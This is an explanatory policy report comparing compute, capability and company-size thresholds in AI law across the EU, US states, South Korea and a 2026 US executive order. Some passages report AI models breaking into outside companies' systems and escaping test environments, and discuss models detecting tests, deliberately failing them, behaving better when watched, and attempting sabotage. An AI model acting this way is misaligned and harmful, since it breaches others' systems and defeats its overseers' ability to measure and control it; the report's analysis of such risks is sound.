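South Korea's AI Basic Act left its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. An operator whose AI system reaches that level must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

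Some proposals would set the limit far lower. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, including one the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Training compute | Where | What follows |
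|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The model normally counts as general-purpose: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | A ban on training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk: evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26 FLOP | South Korea | Risk assessment and incident response, reported to the ministry |
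| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | Frontier-model duties, with heavier ones for large companies |

Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should come with a higher limit, so that fewer developers bear them. MIRI's draft combines the strictest requirement with one of the lowest limits. This makes sense because MIRI aims to stop the development of more capable AI rather than to pick out models for testing. But the draft would prohibit many models already in everyday use without any sign of catastrophe, so the case for it depends almost entirely on what one expects future models to do.

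### How the EU classifies a model

California classifies any model whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations as a frontier model, while exceeding 10^25 in the EU starts a procedure in which the developer can contest the classification.

**Notification.** A developer must estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the limit. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose requiring notification when a company commits resources to the run.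 They also want more clarity about how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the limit.

In the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. The developer would usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Promising strong safeguards does not help, because the European Commission considers that a model still has the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce.

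The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's case. If the Commission plans to refuse, it sends the developer a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can designate a model below the limit on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer.

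Article 52 of the act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" matters more every year because the standard rises as models improve. A model that finishes training in December 2026 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used twice the compute limit but would probably be far behind the leading models, so its developer would have a reasonable case for an exemption. The procedure can therefore correct for an outdated limit, but only one model at a time, because each exemption requires a filing from the developer and a decision from the Commission.

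The Commission may have to make many such decisions. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's 10^25 limit within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the limit, but it had not committed to doing so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

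The Commission's AI Office used the new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first went to developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 package of amendments postponed other parts of the AI Act but not the rules for general-purpose models.

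Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the limit.

### What counts toward the total

California and the EU both count the computing power used in the original training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They also count the later stages, in which developers fine-tune the model on smaller, more specialized data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The EU has detailed guidance on computing that contributes less directly to the model, while California has almost none.

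| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not stated |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not stated |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distills a smaller one | Does not count | Not stated |
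| Training a separate reward model to grade answers | Does not count | Not stated |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not stated |
| Answering users' questions after release | Not stated | Not stated |

Heim and Koessler favored counting only the compute used in the original training run. They observed in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total training compute, and that downstream companies fine-tune the same model many times, so remeasuring compute each time would be a burden with little benefit. The 1% figure is now out of date because developers use far more reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning models. Leaving out that compute would miss much of what makes those models capable.

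The rules on distillation and synthetic data matter most for small models that get their abilities from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses a trillion parameters per token, and the developer has it generate a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student on that text and other data takes another 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

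Under the EU guidelines, the student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the limit, because the teacher's own training does not count. If the developer had instead generated ten trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth, the compute used to generate all ten trillion would count. The total would then be 2.5 × 10^25, above the limit, even though the student trained on the same amount of text.

The Commission has practical reasons for these choices. Once synthetic data is public, nobody can easily tell it from other text on the internet, and a company that distills a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used. But the student model in this example could have much of the teacher model's skill at chemistry or hacking, and the 10^25 presumption would not apply to it, so the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

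New York's RAISE Act originally addressed part of this problem by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. California's definition has no such clause. A court could read its phrase "computing power used to train" broadly enough to include generating synthetic data, but counting the compute used to train the teacher model would stretch the phrase much further.

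Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 limit, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large today. A small modification that removed a model's safeguards would fall far below the cutoff, although it could change the model's risk more than a much larger one that taught it a new language.

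California has no equivalent rule. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with the compute used for later changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. A startup that slightly fine-tunes an open model above the 10^26 threshold might therefore be treated as having trained a frontier model, even though the law aims to spare small companies.

### Does compute track capability and risk?

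The best-known critique of these limits is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that compute is weakly linked to capability, that capability is weakly linked to risk, and that FLOP is a poor measure of compute. She was head of research at Cohere, which sells language models, when she wrote the paper, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes much the same case to policymakers.

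Her evidence on capability is that small models often beat larger ones. Llama 3 8B (2024) outscored Falcon 180B (2023) with about a fifth of the training compute, as estimated by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Better data, better fine-tuning and access to tools such as search can improve a model without much additional training.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute predicts capability well among models trained with similar methods. Falcon and Llama 3 were a generation apart, and Meta could have made an even better model in 2024 by using more compute. This is a good answer to the claim that compute does not matter, but a weaker defense of a fixed legal threshold, which applies the same number to models from different years.

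The link from capability to risk is even looser. The danger from a model that is good at hacking depends on who wants to attack, how well hospitals and banks have secured their systems, and whether defenders use the same model to fix flaws first. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that a filter can be crude if the consequences for the models it catches are mild. The developer of a harmless 10^26 model has to do some tests and paperwork, and in the EU can apply to be excused.

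Hooker's objection to FLOP as a unit is more technical. Developers can train with less precise numbers, which reduces the hardware needed for each operation, but the EU guidelines count low-precision and high-precision operations the same. Two models with equal totals may therefore have used quite different amounts of hardware. The AI Act also refers only to floating-point operations, while the American definitions include integer ones, so a developer that switched to integer arithmetic might be able to argue that the European limit doesn't apply. These flaws look fixable, and a limit set in powers of ten can tolerate some imprecision.

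Using compute as a first filter is much easier to defend for harmless models above the limit than for dangerous models below it, because later tests can clear a harmless model but are never applied to a dangerous one that the filter misses. The EU can in principle correct such misses through its power to designate models below its limit. The state laws have no similar provision, so their coverage depends entirely on whether 10^26 is still the right number.

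### How efficiency erodes a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is roughly 10. A 10^26 limit would then have to be lowered to cover a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that has the same ability.

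Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, found somewhat faster progress. The table shows what the threefold rate and both ends of the 2024 range imply. Its last column starts in October 2023, the date of Executive Order 14110.

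| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 does the work of 10^26 | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 5.8 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate in the table, a developer could now match a 10^26 model from 2023 using a third of the EU's compute limit. The comparison is partly hypothetical, since nobody is known to have trained a 10^26 model in 2023. The 2024 study also measured how well models predict text, and skill at designing weapons may not improve at the same rate. But even at the slowest rate, the developer would need far less compute than the American limit.

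The price of using a model has also been falling, but it is a poor guide to how fast a limit on training compute goes out of date, because it reflects cheaper chips and competition among sellers as well as better methods.

Cheaper hardware lets smaller companies afford to train a 10^26 model, but it does not change what the model can do. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, a figure that matches the efficiency result above only by coincidence. A fixed limit can therefore miss capable models from efficient developers while adding duties for companies it was meant to spare.

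*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 that also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations did in 2024. That clause would have tied the law to ability instead of the amount of computing. The final bill replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have narrowed coverage as computing became cheaper. SB 53 has neither provision.

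Heim and Koessler doubt that limits should fall as fast as efficiency rises. If banks and hospitals learn to defend themselves against what a 2023 model could do, that level of ability is less dangerous in 2026, and lowering the limit to keep covering it would mostly burden small developers. This argument is convincing for many cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools and repair flaws quickly. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because new vaccines still take months to produce and distribute.

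### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Their performance depends on how much computing they use for each question as well as how much went into training. None of the legal limits includes the computing a model uses after release.

Two OpenAI models from early 2025 show how much this can matter. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a very large model without this kind of reasoning, took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, probably took less than 10^25. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it reported that the model scored about 37% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition, while o3-mini scored 87%. A regulator relying on the EU presumption would have examined GPT-4.5 but probably not o3-mini, despite o3-mini's higher score.

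The example has limits. GPT-4.5 did better on tests of factual knowledge and on some other tests, and a model's ability to help with a weapon may depend as much on broad knowledge as on reasoning. Most of the strongest reasoning models also start from a large base model whose training compute is likely to exceed 10^25 operations. California and the EU both count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason as part of its training compute.

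Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They suggest that regulators could set their limits about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. A government worried about what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do would then set its limit at 10^25. Heim and Koessler also expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of scaling, but o3-mini came close to doing so in mathematics.

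If the legal total included the computing used for answers, it would grow with a model's popularity, and a harmless but widely used chatbot would eventually exceed any limit. The computing used also varies by question, since a model might use a thousand tokens on one and a million on another. A cap on the computing per answer would be more sensible, but a developer could not enforce it on people who download the model and run it themselves.

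The better response is to test what the model can do when it uses a lot of compute to answer. EU law allows for this. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, and the AI Act also lets the Commission consider benchmark results.

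## Capability thresholds: limits set by what a model can do

A complete capability threshold has four parts: a task, a level of performance, a procedure for testing whether a model reaches that level, and a consequence if it does. For example, a regulator might restrict a model's release to vetted security firms if the model can break into at least 5 of 20 fully updated test networks without human help, given 50 attempts at each. If the rule left out the number of attempts, two honest testers could reach opposite results.

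The most detailed thresholds in use come from AI companies' own safety frameworks. The table breaks two of them into parts. The weapons threshold comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. The cyberattack threshold is the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* describe.

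| Part | Chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Cyberattack (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Make or obtain a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and deploy it | Find unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them, or carry out a complete attack |
| Level | Significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Success against many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step, or against one hardened target from a high-level instruction |
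| Test | Not fixed in advance | The company's own evaluations, with the right tools and access |
| Consequence | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, searches for jailbreaks, security against theft | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |

Both companies define the task and the level more clearly than the test. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It instead makes a reasoned case in a risk report every three to six months, so its conclusions depend heavily on how it interprets words such as "significantly".

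Anthropic has another threshold for new kinds of weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for comparison. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents risk from building up through small increases from successive models.

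Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. The omission is surprising because, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led to the June 2026 executive order. Anthropic says it handles the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the first weapons level when the help it gives people with low or moderate resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale. The first cyber level is defined similarly. Google DeepMind also uses lower "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

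### What crossing a threshold has triggered

Anthropic first applied its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold but could not rule it out, so it added the safeguards. This was sensible, given how imprecise such trials are.

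In early August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reported. On September 1, the company confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, it released Astra broadly, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

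OpenAI slowed Astra's release and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The threshold also affects ordinary customers, because the company's safeguards can pause or stop a user's task by mistake or when the work has nothing to do with security.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI evidently judged its safeguards for Astra to be adequate. It may well have been right, but OpenAI stood to gain from the release, and it also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

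In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, which serves as an early warning. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

A model can also do damage without reaching the highest threshold. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had designated neither as Critical, its highest threshold. According to Forlini (2026), Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. A threshold for hacking ability would not prevent such incidents by itself, because they also depend on how a model behaves and how well its developer contains it.

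### The June 2026 executive order

The US government's own capability threshold is a classified cyberattack benchmark. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2, 2026, gave three departments 60 days to develop it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

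Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a limited release to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government may choose together. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the limited release comes first. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

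The order therefore has all four parts of a threshold, but the test and the required level are secret, and the consequence is voluntary. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government will share the required level with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The benchmark covers only one catastrophic risk, cyberattack. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The government tests for biological and chemical risks elsewhere, but a worrying result on biology does not make a model "covered" under the order. Shortly before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google,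 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

The order is still better than a compute threshold in one respect, because it measures a dangerous ability directly. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a mandatory system would need a working government benchmark as its foundation, and that this would be a stronger foundation than Biden's 2023 order provided. A later Congress could attach duties to the benchmark, but someone outside the government would first have to be able to check that it works.

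### The framework the White House has not published

The order also called for a voluntary framework explaining how developers would take part. The White House finalized it in August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the briefings, who had to rely on memory because officials did not let them photograph the document.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Read literally, "national security risk" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be broader than the benchmark it is supposed to implement. During the government's review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees'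 access and log everyone who used it.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. An open model would be harder to control than a closed one with the same hacking ability, since nobody can recall the copies after release. The administration may have made the exception to protect American open models from delay. If so, it gave up the government's only chance to examine such a model while officials could still stop its release.

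A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reported that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One source summarized the definition as "you know what I mean". The final text also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, despite the break-in at Hugging Face.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Federal agencies faced a lawsuit by then, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

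Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen, and attackers might learn something from the questions. Another defense, from Semafor's *View*, is that there is little to hide yet, because nobody has a settled way to certify a model as safe and the government mainly wants early notice of what is coming.

Neither argument requires a secret threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that for decades the government has published its export control limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. It could likewise publish a description of the AI ability that triggers a review, much as OpenAI does for its Critical level, and keep the test questions secret.

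Critics also doubt that participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Two weeks after the government's June order forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out face no penalty under the executive order, but may be at a disadvantage for government contracts and early access to other developers' models.

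Both episodes happened before the framework was final, so they are better evidence of the government's leverage than of how the framework works. But after what happened in June, a company would need a very good reason to refuse.

The agencies have published one related document, but it doesn't define which models are covered. On October 16, the standards institute NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include tightly restricting network access, having ways to shut an agent down quickly, and assessing risk before each training run or evaluation.

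CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on December 3 that the AI companies that signed the September accord with Trump had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

### Laws that let companies set their own thresholds

Unlike the executive order, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to state their own capability thresholds. The law defines the catastrophe, such as 50 deaths from a chemical weapon, and the company decides how skilled in chemistry a model must be to make it a serious possibility. Two companies could therefore comply with the same law while setting very different limits.

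One argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know their models best and employ many of the people who can design the tests. They can also update a threshold much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of weapons in May 2026 to fit the danger better, and published the change the day it took effect. If the old wording had been in a statute, the mistake might have lasted until the next legislative session.

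The main objection to capability thresholds is that a company can set them very high. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI's own contribution roughly doubles the rate of AI progress. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to 9 times more training compute, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to 81 times more compute (9 × 9).

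A model that did 90% of the researchers' work would not meet the first condition and might not meet the second. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model over this threshold and its public version omits important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

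A company can also change its framework. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The main developers' changes have gone in both directions:

- **October 2024:** Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs.
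- **April 2025:** OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard.
- **September 2025:** Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk closely related to the one OpenAI had dropped.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with more flexible plans.

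The last change was the most important. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

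Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Critics see the change as a broken promise, and thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it undermines the case for relying on thresholds that companies set themselves. If competition can make a careful company relax its limits, a law that lets every company write its own limits will have the same weakness. Anthropic seems to agree, because it concludes in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

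The state laws make the thresholds developers set for themselves more binding than voluntary promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, so the company may not ignore a threshold that its model has crossed. But it can raise the threshold if it publishes a justification, and the statute gives no official the power to reject the new one.

### What the tests can miss

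A developer can test a model's abilities only after training has produced something to test, and by then employees may already be using it, so compute remains useful as a first filter. Testing can also be dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI further isolated its testing environments to prevent models from escaping and getting into other companies' systems.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who runs the task once will probably see the model fail, but one who runs it 20 times has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^20).

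For hacking, the higher figure is usually closer to the real danger, because an attacker can check which attempt worked. For a pathogen, the lower figure may be more realistic, because an amateur with 20 sets of instructions has no easy way to tell which one is right. A threshold should therefore set the number of attempts based on how easily a real attacker could recognize success.

Developers have sometimes tested their models less thoroughly than they could have. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as running a task many times and keeping the best result, or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Still, developers have little commercial reason to test more thoroughly when a high score would stop them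 from releasing a model.

As models improve, tests also become less able to show that a model is below a threshold, so a formal finding that it is can hide how close the decision was. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Despite its conclusion, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

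A model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during evaluations that it thought it was being tested, and the company warns in its current policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model could hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, or it could behave better than it would in normal use. The second problem is more serious for loss-of-control risk, because a developer needs to know what the model will do when it thinks nobody is checking.

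Test results can leave a lot of uncertainty even if the model never recognizes that it is being tested. If a model attempts sabotage in none of 1,000 realistic tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would attempt sabotage about 3,000 times a day. To bring the upper limit down to one attempt a day, a developer would need about three million tests with no sabotage attempts.

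Loss of control is also hard to test because it depends on where and how the model is used. Anthropic's threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects. The same model might meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it could interfere with the training of its successors, but not as a homework assistant.

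In October, NIST and its partner agencies defined a control incident as significant actions by an AI agent that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and do not count it. The definition will help companies count incidents consistently, but they cannot use it to predict which models will cause one.

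### Who writes the government's tests

On June 18, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, criticized this measurement gap in a plan for federal legislation that OpenAI had released on the day of the executive order. OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main state requirements nationally, override state laws on the same risks, and eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release.

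Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the plan depends on tests that do not exist. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and no agreed way to evaluate even cyber and weapons abilities. If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had developed the tests, the country could for a time have neither working state rules nor a working federal system.

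OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that some collaboration is unavoidable because those companies have most of the expertise. But whoever designs the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, and a neutral law that relies on the industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep final control over their content.

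OpenAI's plan partly addresses the objection about timing. It would give CAISI new responsibilities gradually and make evaluations compulsory only once the agency had enough expertise and capacity. But it does not attach the same condition to overriding the state laws, so those laws could still be overridden before evaluations become compulsory.

The lack of agreed tests is also a weaker objection to some thresholds than to others. Anthropic's weapons trial gave the company useful evidence even though it followed no common standard. There is much less evidence of this kind for loss of control.

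Khan's other main criticism is that CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and that a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Evaluation would then be weakest when the agency was busiest. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their releases and that no single institution should be the gatekeeper. Khan sees value in keeping a government censor out of the process, but suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

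Khan also questions whether the country needs a new industry of certified private evaluators when it has only about five frontier developers. Government staff could test so few developers' models, and they would have better access to classified information and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies. But the staff would need experience that is rare outside those companies, so CAISI would have to compete with their salaries and set strict rules for people who move between CAISI and the companies.

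## Company-size limits and exemptions

Early supporters of compute thresholds expected them to exempt small companies automatically, because few could afford such large training runs, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* noted. But if computing prices keep halving about every two years, the 10^26 FLOP run that Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million in 2024 will cost less than $20 million in 2028.

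Lawmakers have added a company-size test, usually based on revenue or AI spending, to compute thresholds. In American laws and bills, the compute threshold determines whether a developer has any duties, and the size test determines whether it has the expensive ones. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Rep. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act takes this approach because Congress should focus on the largest developers and most advanced models without undermining innovation.

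### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that company size should be the main test. Their sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

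Supporters of company-size limits point out that companies change more slowly than the technology does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute thresholds worked best while developers improved models mainly through bigger training runs, which needed chips and electricity that governments could track. Reasoning models weakened the link between the size of a training run and a model's abilities. A spending test would probably still cover a company that gets its results from better training methods, or from hundreds of small models working together, because it still has to pay for researchers and chips.

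Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company has one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no secret knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker model that does. Using the two together could create serious risks that neither poses alone.

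Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because it can make a safe product risky overnight by changing how it operates. The comparison fits a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, where it can change the safeguards at any time. It fits downloadable models less well, because a developer has little control over copies people already have, much as a drug company has little control over pills it has sold.

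A company-size test also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, which a law that applied only to models with a proven dangerous ability would do.

One objection is that a developer could avoid the limit by splitting itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that a sham split would be obvious.

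The objection that a company test misses dangerous models from smaller developers is harder to answer. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that costs $500 million to train today will cost about $56 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for models behind the frontier. They favor protecting critical infrastructure against attack, and doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation.

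Their argument therefore supports company-wide duties more strongly than it supports dropping the model test. They accept that a law could combine the two by placing company-wide duties on any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after their paper appeared, comes close to this.

### What each tier adds

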